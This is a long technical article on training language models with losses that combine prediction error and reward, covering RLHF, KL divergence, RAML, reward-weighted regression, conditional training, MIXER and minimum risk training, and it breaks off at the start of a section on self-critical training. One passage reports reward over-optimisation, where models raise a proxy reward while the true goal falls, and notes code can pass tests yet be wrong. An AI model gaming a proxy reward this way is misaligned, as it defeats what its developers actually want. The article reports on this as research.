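# Training losses that combine prediction error with reward

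## Prediction losses, rewards and the ways to combine them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower a quantity called the loss. For most of training, the loss measures prediction error, which is higher when the model gave less probability to text that people wrote. Later, developers usually introduce a reward, a score for text that the model itself produced. The score may come from a second model that predicts human judgements, or from an automatic check such as running a program's tests.

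Training can use prediction error and reward in separate stages or combine them in a single loss. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used an early mixture of the two to train small networks for translation, summarisation and image captioning. A later combination, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes its reward from a model of human preferences. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were all trained with RLHF.

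### The likelihood loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the probability of a whole sequence y is the product of the steps:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives a sequence, averaged over the sequences in the data. That probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. This loss is also called cross-entropy or next-token prediction loss. Pretraining applies it to a huge corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it to example answers,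 with every probability conditional on a prompt x.

Ranzato and colleagues criticize this loss for being word-level. *SEARNN* (2017) corrects that description, pointing out that the terms add up to the log-probability of the entire sequence, so the loss is a sequence-level one that splits into local terms. Each prediction is still conditioned on a prefix from the data, never on one the model generated.

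The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a probability forecast gets the best expected score when it equals the true probability. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that, up to rescaling, it is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened. A model with the best possible likelihood loss therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data. Aboulalaâ concludes that a high probability means an output is typical, not that it is correct.

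### Expected reward and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs or actions. A reward function r(x, y) gives a number to output y for prompt x, and training aims to raise the expected reward, the average of r over outputs sampled from the policy:

J = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible outputs y

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that answers a sum correctly 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.3.

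To improve J, training needs its gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in parameter space that raises J fastest. Nobody can add up a sum over every possible output. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way out. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p = p · ∇log p, and with this substitution the gradient of the sum becomes an average over the policy's own outputs, which sampling can estimate. The result is the policy gradient, and its simplest version is the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. Set beside the update from the likelihood loss, it looks familiar:

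- Likelihood: average of 1 · ∇log p(y | x), over outputs y from the data
- Reward: average of r(x, y) · ∇log p(y | x), over outputs y from the model

Prediction-loss and reward updates both push up the log-probabilities of samples, but they differ in where the samples come from and how much weight each one gets. Wang and colleagues organize their survey around these differences, sorting methods by data source and by the "gradient coefficient" in front of ∇log p.

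Ranzato and colleagues show that the likelihood loss and REINFORCE have similar gradients with respect to the scores from which the network computes its word probabilities. For the likelihood loss, the gradient is the predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 at the correct word. REINFORCE replaces the correct word with the word the model sampled and multiplies the result by the reward minus a baseline. A policy gradient is therefore next-word training on the model's own output, with a weight that is negative when the reward is below the baseline.

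The baseline is an estimate of the usual reward. In the arithmetic example, a baseline of 0.3 gives right answers a weight of 0.7 and wrong ones −0.3, so training now directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, which produced no update before. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log p over the policy's own samples zero.

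Training is on-policy when it uses outputs sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy when it uses fixed data, whether written by people or another model. The source of the samples can vary independently of their weights, as in two methods described by Wang and colleagues. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws answers once from a frozen SFT model and trains on the correct ones with the ordinary likelihood loss, so the data are fixed, and correct answers have weight 1 and incorrect ones 0. Its online variant uses the same weights but draws new answers from the current model.

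### Why anyone combines them

On a single example, the likelihood loss depends only on the probability the model gives the target. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, write that "all negative outputs are equally wrong". In translation, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a sentence with one odd synonym or to gibberish. A trained network still gives near misses more probability than gibberish because it generalises across examples, but the loss does not require this. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, recast likelihood training as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the training example and minus infinity for everything else.

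In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) note that the likelihood objective cannot distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it raises the probability of bad human summaries as well as good ones. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters against a reward model of human preferences. People preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times as large. Some of the advantage came from length, since controlling for it reduced the preference for the reward-trained models over the references by about five percentage points.

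Ranzato and colleagues use the term "exposure bias" for the gap between training on correct prefixes and generating from the model's own. A model that makes an error early in a sentence must continue from a prefix unlike anything in training, and errors can accumulate. On-policy training closes this gap because the model trains on prefixes it generated.

The most immediate defect of reward is that a model can find it almost impossible to obtain any. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are at least 10⁴⁰ possible outputs, and a random policy will practically never produce a good one. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start in any reasonable time. Reward became usable only after likelihood training had narrowed the model's effective choice of next word from roughly 10,000 options to about 50. More recent systems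 still depend on likelihood training. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that reward alone can draw out long reasoning without any supervised reasoning data, but DeepSeek-R1 started from a model already pretrained with the likelihood loss.

Reward is also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary a single reward, and a plain policy gradient applies such a reward to every token, including those that did not affect it. The likelihood loss instead has a target for each token.

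The reward used in training is seldom exactly what people want to maximise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, distinguish an unobserved gold reward, which encodes human preferences, from a proxy reward fitted to a limited set of pairwise comparisons. Training optimises the proxy, but the gold reward is the standard for judging the result. Experiments need a gold reward they can compute, so they use a large reward model in place of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model with 6 billion parameters to label data for smaller proxies, and Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion. Gao and colleagues found that as training increased the proxy reward, the gold reward rose and later fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable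 rewards (RLVR), which bases the reward on an automatic check such as whether the final answer is correct, narrows the gap between the two rewards but does not close it, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Most ways of combining prediction and reward involve the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions q and p over the same outputs it is

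KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log [q(y) / p(y)]

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them can change its value. Suppose that in the data 90% of replies to some prompt are A and 10% are B, and that a very crude model can only split its probability evenly between them or always answer A.

| Model's setting | KL(data ‖ model), forward | KL(model ‖ data), reverse |
|---|---|---|
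| A 50%, B 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| A 100%, B 0% | infinite | 0.11 |

The forward direction favours the even split, because its loss is infinite if something that occurs in the data gets zero probability. The reverse direction favours always answering A. Forward KL therefore spreads probability over everything in the data (mode-covering), while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on the main outcomes (mode-seeking). Collapse onto one outcome is still penalised under reverse KL, because the missing outcome adds nothing to the sum but the surplus probability on A adds 0.11. *TMPO* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in describing this collapse as free of penalty.

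The choice of direction matters because real networks cannot represent every distribution. A model that could would reach zero in both directions by matching the data distribution exactly.

Minimising the negative log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, because the two differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Expected reward alone contains no divergence, and maximising it puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs. With a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model, maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the reference distribution reweighted towards high reward.

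In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on a new task damaged performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning did, in experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They explain this with a toy simulation in which forward KL represents SFT, reverse KL represents reinforcement learning, and the target has an old peak for existing knowledge and a new one for the task to learn. When the policy was a single bell curve, forward KL forgot a little less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak against 0.70 for reverse KL. When the policy had two peaks, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other largely unchanged, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. In the language models, removing the KL penalty mostly made little difference, and they attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy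 data. The term "mode-seeking" describes the optimum for a limited model, and it is a poor predictor of how a model changes during training.

### Four places where reward can enter

Reward can affect the targets or weights of the likelihood loss. The loss is still −Σ w(y) · log p(y | x), but w depends on reward. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the crudest case, where each weight is either 1 or 0. Norouzi and colleagues instead train on altered versions of the correct answer, sampling higher-scoring versions more often. These samples don't have to come from the model being trained, so the method is about as simple as ordinary likelihood training.

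Reward can also be an added term, so that one loss combines prediction error on data with expected reward on the model's own samples, with a coefficient that sets their balance. In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) write the objective as expected reward minus μ times the forward KL from demonstrations to the model. Its gradient is a policy gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient. They conclude from this that the two can train together "without intrinsic conflict", but the algebra shows only that the gradients add. They can still conflict. If a demonstration scores below the baseline, the likelihood term raises its probability and the reward term lowers it.

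In RLHF, reward is the main term, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a predictive model. Stiennon and colleagues maximise the reward model's score minus β · log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)], where p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model from which the policy started. The original data affect this loss only through the reference model. The penalty is a reverse KL, whereas the term added by Lv and colleagues is a forward KL.

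Finally, the reward can measure how well the model predicts. A model might write out some reasoning, state a probability that an event will happen, and receive as its reward the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The likelihood loss uses the same scoring rule, but here the forecast is a sampled output, and fidelity means agreement with events, or with whatever else the model has to predict, rather than imitation of how people write.

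A single system can use several of these combinations, one after another or at once. Each can be judged by how it affects both proxy and gold reward, and how closely the model matches the data.

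## Building reward into the targets, weights and labels of a prediction loss

Reward can be built into an ordinary likelihood loss. Training still raises the log-probability of given text, but reward determines which text is used, how much weight each piece gets, or what label it carries. Most of these methods train on fixed data, which avoids the noisy gradients and slow sampling of reinforcement learning but limits them to what the data contain.

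### Reward in the targets

Ordinary likelihood training has one target for each input, the reference answer y\*. In reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), Norouzi and colleagues replace it with a distribution over answers. Each answer's share depends on its reward r(y, y\*), which measures how close it comes to the reference:

q(y | y\*) = exp(r(y, y\*) / τ) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so the shares add to 1. The temperature τ sets how widely the targets spread. As τ approaches 0, all the probability moves onto the reference and RAML becomes ordinary likelihood training.

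Suppose the reference is "the cat sat", the vocabulary has 11 words, and answers must be three words long. Let the reward be minus the number of wrong words. Each position has ten wrong options, and at τ = 0.5 each wrong word multiplies an answer's weight by e⁻², or about 0.135.

| Wrong words | Number of answers | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 8% |
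| 1 | 30 | 0.135 | 4.06 | 31% |
| 2 | 300 | 0.0183 | 5.49 | 42% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.00248 | 2.48 | 19% |

The reference is still the most probable single answer, but training would draw it only about one time in 13 because there are so many altered answers. Halving τ to 0.25 raises its share to 60%.

Sampling from q means picking a number of errors according to its share in the table, then picking at random among the answers with that many errors. For speech, Norouzi and colleagues count errors by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Counting the sequences at each distance exactly is difficult when words repeat, so they use an approximation. For a reference of length m and a vocabulary of size v, about (2m + 1)v sequences are one edit away, because a substitution can occur at m positions and an insertion at m + 1,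 with a deletion treated as substitution by an empty symbol.

The RAML loss is −Σ q(y | y\*) · log p(y | x). Each training step samples an answer from q and makes an ordinary likelihood update on it. The network and its gradient computation stay the same, and the answers can be sampled in advance, during data preparation. Unlike REINFORCE, RAML can train a randomly initialized network.

### The same optimum from opposite directions

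RAML is closely related to a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. That version minimises

L_RL = −(expected reward under p) − τ · H(p)

The proof of the link takes two substitutions. By definition, log q = r/τ − log Z. Putting this into the KL divergence from the model to q gives

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log p − Σ p log q = −H(p) − (expected reward) / τ + log Z = L_RL / τ + log Z

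Z does not depend on the model, so minimising L_RL is the same as minimising KL(p ‖ q). In the other direction,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log q − Σ q log p = L_RAML − H(q)

and H(q) is also fixed. Both divergences reach zero only when p = q, so the two losses share an optimum. When a network is too limited to reach it, RAML is on the mode-covering side. Norouzi and colleagues show that the gap between the two objectives is a difference of two variances, which gets smaller as τ grows.

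The optimal RLHF policy has the same exponential form, but it multiplies exp(r/β) by a reference model's probabilities, while q in effect starts from a uniform distribution over all outputs.

### Did reward cause the gains?

Norouzi and colleagues first tested RAML on TIMIT, which contains recordings of people reading English sentences aloud. A recurrent network transcribed the recordings into phones, the basic sounds of speech, and the reward was minus the edit distance. They tried nine temperatures and trained each model four times. The average phone error rate on the test set fell from 22.18% with likelihood training to 19.89% at τ = 0.90, then rose to 20.41% at τ = 1.00. The same temperature was best on the development set, so the result does not depend on picking τ to suit the test data. At τ = 0.90, almost every target contained errors, often five to nine in a sequence of 20 phones.

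"Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction" tested its method on English-to-French translation, using 36 million training sentence pairs from the WMT'14 benchmark. Translations were scored by BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences they share with a human translation. Average BLEU was 36.50 for the baseline, 36.91 at temperature τ = 0.85 and 36.57 at τ = 0.95. All five temperatures tested beat the baseline by small margins. Each average covers about 70 evaluations during one late pass through the data, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

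In the translation experiment, the reward counted only substituted words, so a synonym lowered the reward as much as a random noun did. RAML therefore amounted to replacing random words in the target sentences, with τ controlling how many. Tan and colleagues show that adding random noise to training data fits the same mathematical framework as RAML, with a cruder reward. Noise is also commonly used to prevent overfitting. Norouzi and colleagues compared RAML only with likelihood training, so some of the gain may have come from noise rather than from information in the reward.

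The temperatures do not transfer well, so anyone applying the formula to a new task has to search for τ again. Norouzi and colleagues report that more than 60% of 20-phone targets stay intact at τ = 0.6. With 61 phones to choose from, their printed formula would leave well under 1% intact at that temperature, so the experiments evidently involved some further scaling.

Later tests of RAML found modest gains. On a smaller German-to-English dataset, Tan and colleagues reported that it raised BLEU from 31.99 to 32.51, averaged over five runs. In summarisation, it raised ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, from 36.11 to 36.30, which is within the spread between runs. A simpler method that feeds the model some of its own predictions reached 36.59.

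### What a model learns when several answers are right

When a question has several good answers, RAML has several target distributions for the same input. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) shows what the model learns in this case.

Suppose people answer a question with A 40% of the time, B 30% and C 30%. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference exactly. B and C are near paraphrases, so each earns 0.8 when the other is the reference. All other pairs earn 0. A perfectly trained likelihood model would rate A as most probable, but A's expected reward is 0.4, while B and C each have an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54. Choosing the answer with the highest expected reward is called the Bayes decision rule.

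The softmax Q-distribution of Ma and colleagues gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(expected reward / τ), so its most probable answer is always the Bayes choice. RAML approximates this distribution, but it computes a target distribution for each reference and then averages those, instead of averaging the rewards first. In the example, a perfect RAML model at τ = 1 gives B 33.4% and A 33.1%, so it narrowly makes the right choice, B. At τ = 0.5 it gives A 36% and B 32%, so it wrongly chooses A.

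Ma and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2R/τ, where R is the largest possible reward. A high temperature τ therefore improves the approximation, but it also flattens the targets until they carry little information. Ma and colleagues also prove that the error is small near τ = 0 if the answers to each input cluster tightly around one of them, but the answers in the example do not. The corrected method has made little difference in practice. On image captioning with several reference captions per image, likelihood training scored 26.91 BLEU, while at τ = 0.9 RAML scored 27.62 and the corrected method scored 27.54.

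In their other experiments, the results depended on both the temperature and the measure of success. In recognising names in text, RAML raised the standard F1 score from 84.9 to 86.0 at τ = 0.2, but lowered it to 82.1 at τ = 0.9. When they counted only answers that matched the reference exactly, likelihood training did better than RAML in two of three tasks, with 39.9% against 39.4% in parsing and 3.79% against 3.35% in translation. This is consistent with the likelihood loss, which in effect rewards only exact matches.

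### Reward in the weights

RAML needs a reference answer and a reward simple enough to sample outputs in proportion to its exponential. Often the data are instead outputs with scores, such as web pages rated by a classifier or a robot's recorded actions and their results. Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced for robot control in 2007, keeps each output and multiplies its likelihood loss by exp(r/β). Like τ, the temperature β sets how strongly reward counts.

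Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, improved the method by using an action's advantage A: the total reward that followed the action, minus the amount V that was to be expected in that situation. Their derivation has three steps:

1. Look for the policy with the highest expected advantage, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the policy μ that collected the data.
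2. Solve this with a Lagrange multiplier β. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to μ · exp(A/β).
3. Fit a network to that policy by minimising the forward KL. The data already come from μ, so this becomes a likelihood loss in which each recorded action has weight exp(A/β).

Subtracting V changes how much weight the loss gives to each situation, but not the ratio between the weights of two actions in the same situation. Without this baseline, the loss concentrates on situations where returns were high whatever the policy did. Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their method reached an average return of 9,136 over five runs, against 1,400 for reward-weighted regression. DDPG, the best of the established algorithms they tested on that task, reached 10,563. On a harder humanoid task, another established algorithm,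 SAC, reached 8,048 against 4,996 for their method. When trained on fixed recordings of a million steps per task, advantage weighting matched or beat the policies that had made the recordings.

When β is small, exponential weights can concentrate training on very few samples. Suppose one of ten samples has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. A standard measure of the effective number of samples is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 8.4 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the best sample weighs 22,000 times as much as any other, and the effective number is almost exactly 1. The model then effectively trains on a single sample, and if that sample's reward is wrong, the others have too little weight to correct for it. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because extreme ones can make the gradients explode. A cap also limits the concentration, but it gives the same weight to all samples that reach it, even if their rewards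 differ.

### Lowering the probability of bad text

Exponential weights are always positive. Even the worst output in the data gets a push upwards, and loses probability only because others get a bigger one. Filtering, which drops everything below a threshold, sets the push to zero. Unlikelihood training makes it negative. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, add a term for each unwanted token c:

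loss = −log p(correct token) − α · log(1 − p(c))

The second term falls as p(c) falls. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for c is proportional to p(c), so it is large while the bad token is probable and shrinks as the token becomes rare. Giving a bad example a negative weight in the ordinary likelihood loss instead makes the gradient proportional to 1 − p(c), so on fixed data it stays near its maximum even after the token has become very improbable.

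Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens that had already appeared, to reduce repetition, a known fault of likelihood-trained models. They did not use reward. When a likelihood-trained model always chose the most probable word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences it generated were repeats, against 0.6% in human text. Penalising earlier tokens cut this to 28.3%, and also penalising repeats in the model's own continuations cut it to 5.8%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose only from 25.64 to 26.72, so models with nearly equal prediction error can generate very different text. The method would use reward if it penalised tokens that scored below a threshold instead of tokens that had already appeared.

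### Reward as a label

Conditional training keeps all the data and pushes all of it up. It places a control token before each piece of text, one token for text that scored above a threshold and another for text below it. The model learns to predict both kinds, and at use the prompt begins with the token for good text. By Bayes' rule, the distribution it aims for is

p(text | good) ∝ p(text) · P(good | text)

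Filtering targets the same distribution, but the model learns nothing from the discarded text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as training that conditions a prior, the pretrained model, on evidence about what people prefer.

The idea is also used in control. Decision Transformer (2021) trains a sequence model on rewards, states and actions, then generates actions conditional on a high reward. Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) likewise gives the policy the desired reward as an input and trains it to predict the actions that go with that reward.

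### A comparison in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the methods directly in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens with the plain likelihood loss, filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood, and reward- and advantage-weighted regression. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python that follows the PEP8 style guide. Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of the training data. To see how much each method reduced general ability, they measured the KL divergence from the much larger GPT-3, or from a code model for the Python task.

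Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. It cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it was the only method that no other method beat on both scores in any task. Filtering was a strong second and produced the cleanest Python style, but it moved the model furthest from the larger model on two tasks. Unlikelihood worked well against toxicity and poorly elsewhere. The two weighted methods barely improved behaviour and still reduced ability. For reward-weighted regression, this may be partly because the weights varied too little. On toxicity, rewards ran from −1 to 0 and the chosen β was 1, so the most offensive sentence still had 37% of the weight of the cleanest.

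Conditional training roughly matched plain likelihood training on standard language tests but did worse at writing working programs. It was more robust when another language model searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, though scores for bad text kept rising through all ten rounds of that search for every method.

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether feedback could wait until after pretraining. They trained models on likelihood for 50% or 90% of the training budget and applied the feedback methods for the remainder. On personal information, conditional training from the start ended at a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered the last half of training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The models had the same total budget, so the gap comes from when feedback began. But the later stage used only variants of supervised fine-tuning. They had also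 tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and left it out because its results were not competitive, so the experiment does not show that pretraining with feedback beats a well-tuned RLHF system.

A second reservation is that the same tools scored the training data and the results. The improvements are therefore all in proxy reward, and nobody checked whether, for example, human readers found the text less offensive.

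### Larger models and rewritten data

Korbak and colleagues mention an early follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, whose developers put control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters, using scores from a safety classifier to decide which text to rewrite as well as which to label. A language model rewrote mildly harmful pages as explanations that put the content in context, and the worst pages as refusals and moral lessons. The researchers also inserted a warning token into pages with harmful content, at random positions making up 5% of each page's length. During generation, the system discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token.

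The main measure was the share of harmful requests a model complied with after safety training followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Right after safety training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests, and differences appeared only after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
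| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens added | about 8% |

Filtering alone worsened the results here, although it had worked well for Korbak and colleagues, probably because the two experiments tested different things. A model that has seen little offensive text will rarely produce any unprompted, but it has seen no examples of how to respond to a harmful request.

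When Maini and colleagues introduced the warning token only in fine-tuning, about 30% of the requests succeeded. They take this as evidence that safety measures have to begin in pretraining. But the token's timing may not explain the whole difference between the 30% and 8% models, because the first had ordinary pretraining data, while the second appears to have also had the rewritten text, refusals and lessons. The drop from 20.0% to about 8% is a better estimate of what the tokens added.

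### What the data leave out

A method that learns from fixed data cannot discover outputs missing from that data. RAML explores outputs beyond its references, but only those near them, as Tan and colleagues point out. An excellent translation that shares few words with the reference has almost no probability under q. Policy gradients can find such a translation because they sample from the model. Extending RAML in this way would require sampling from all possible texts in proportion to exp(r/τ), which is easy when the reward is based on edit distance but impractical when it comes from a learned model of human preferences.

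Weighted regression can go beyond its original data by collecting more. In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues let each improved policy act, added the results to the stored data, and trained again on the mixture. The loss is still a weighted likelihood, but the procedure is now reinforcement learning and requires new samples from each policy. With conditional training, a user can try to go beyond the data by requesting a higher reward than any the model saw, but nothing in training determines what the model should then produce.

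Luck causes a further problem when the same action can lead to different rewards. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.6, while a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If the data contain both equally often, a model conditioned on a reward of 1 will always take the risky action, because only that action ever earned 1, and its expected reward will be 0.1. Exponential weights can fail in the same way. At β = 1 the safe action has the higher average weight, 1.82 against 1.17, but at β = 0.1 the risky one does, with about 2,200 against 400. This problem does not arise for text scored by a fixed classifier, since the same text always gets the same score.

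## Adding an expected-reward loss to a likelihood loss

From 2015, researchers in translation and summarisation tried to get the benefits of both likelihood and reward by adding the two losses:

loss = −(expected reward on the model's own outputs) + λ · (likelihood loss on reference outputs)

The coefficient λ sets how much prediction counts. Later systems use the same sum with pretraining text or demonstrations in the likelihood term.

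### A schedule from likelihood to reward

MIXER, the method of Ranzato and colleagues, divides each sentence between the two losses instead of weighting them. Training begins with 20 or 25 passes through the data on likelihood alone. In the next stage, the likelihood loss covers all but the last two or three words of each sentence. The model generates those last words itself, and a policy gradient trains it on them using a score for the whole sentence. Every five passes, the part trained on reward grows by another two or three words, until it covers the whole sentence. For headlines of up to 15 words, this takes about eight stages.

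One of the comparison methods also fed the model its own words during training, but it kept the likelihood loss and used no reward. Comparing against this method helps separate the effect of reward from the effect of correcting exposure bias.

| Task and score | Likelihood | Own words, no reward | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
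| Image captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, training the model on its own generated words gave most of MIXER's improvement over likelihood training. In summarisation, the same approach lowered the score, and only MIXER did better than likelihood training. MIXER's gain also depended on which metric was used as the reward. A headline model trained with ROUGE as the reward scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 from likelihood training alone, while one trained with BLEU as the reward scored 9.32.

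*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of its schedule and to settings such as the learning rate. MIXER gives every word the reward of the whole sentence. The paper's method instead estimates the future reward of each partial sentence by completing it with random samples, which made training faster and more stable.

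### Minimum risk training

MIXER learns from one sampled sentence at a time, whereas *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) compares many. "Risk" here means expected loss, which is the negative of the expected reward. In the paper's example, three candidate translations have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.50, and changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.83.

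For a real sentence, the method samples 100 translations from the model, drops duplicates, adds the reference translation, and treats this set as if it were complete. Within the set, each candidate gets the share

Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

and the gradient of the expected reward under Q is

α · Σ Q(y) · (r(y) − r̄) · ∇log p(y)

where r̄ is the average reward under Q. This is a policy gradient whose baseline comes from the candidates themselves. The reference translation is always in the set and no candidate can score higher, so its weight is practically always positive. A likelihood update on the reference is thus built into the reward loss, without a separate coefficient.

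The results depend heavily on the smoothing parameter α. One candidate sentence can plausibly be e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as probable as another. With α = 1, the less probable candidate then has practically no influence. With α = 0.1, the more probable one has 7.4 times the weight of the other, and with α = 0.005 it has only 1.1 times the weight. Shen and colleagues found that 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically, 0.005 worked best, and 0.0001 was worse again. Since α also multiplies the whole gradient, a very small value nearly stops learning.

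Minimum risk training raised the BLEU score of a likelihood-trained model from 30.70 to 37.34 on the Chinese-to-English validation set. The gains were much smaller for English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (16.45 to 18.02). One suggested explanation is that the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence and the others had one. Two evaluators compared Chinese-to-English translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred minimum risk training for 54% of the sentences and likelihood training for 22%, and the other preferred them for 53% and 25%.

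Optimising a metric directly did not always improve it the most. Training with translation edit rate, an error measure, as the loss lowered it from 60.85 to 53.83, but training for BLEU lowered it slightly further, to 53.48.

A further, theoretical objection is that the version with a renormalised sample does not maximise expected reward, as Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. In their counterexample, expected reward peaks when the model's single parameter is 0.25, but the method converges to about 0.295. This lowers expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605, but other ways of setting up the parameter can put the point of convergence arbitrarily far from the peak.

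### Google's mixed objective

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) applied the weighted sum to a large translation system in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They first trained the model on likelihood until it converged, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English to French. They then trained it on the weighted sum for about three more days, with λ = 0.017.

BLEU suits whole collections of text better than single sentences, so the reward was a variant called GLEU. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference. The score is the lower of precision (the share of the output's sequences that match) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences that match). The baseline for each source sentence was the average reward of 15 sampled translations.

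Mixed training raised BLEU for English to French from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. For English to German, BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, despite a gain of about 0.4 on the development set. A better search procedure could achieve part of the French gain. On the development data, mixed training added 1.7 points when the system looked only for the most probable translation, but 0.8 when the search also used well-tuned corrections for length and untranslated words.

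Human raters saw no improvement from reward training. People fluent in both languages scored French translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. The translations came from combinations of eight models, before and after reward training. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44, compared with 4.82 for human translations. Wu and colleagues note that the sample was small and that the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, but they still left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data. They included the likelihood term to stabilise training and report no run without it, so their results do not show what it contributed.

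### The summarisation experiment that separated the two losses

A test on news summaries did compare reward alone with the mixture. It used self-critical training, which *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) introduced. MIXER had trained an extra predictor to estimate its baseline. Self-critical training instead uses the reward of the model's greedy output as the baseline. The greedy output is the text the model produces by always choosing the most probable next word. Training raises the probability of a sampled output only if it earns a higher reward than this text, which is what the model would produce in use.

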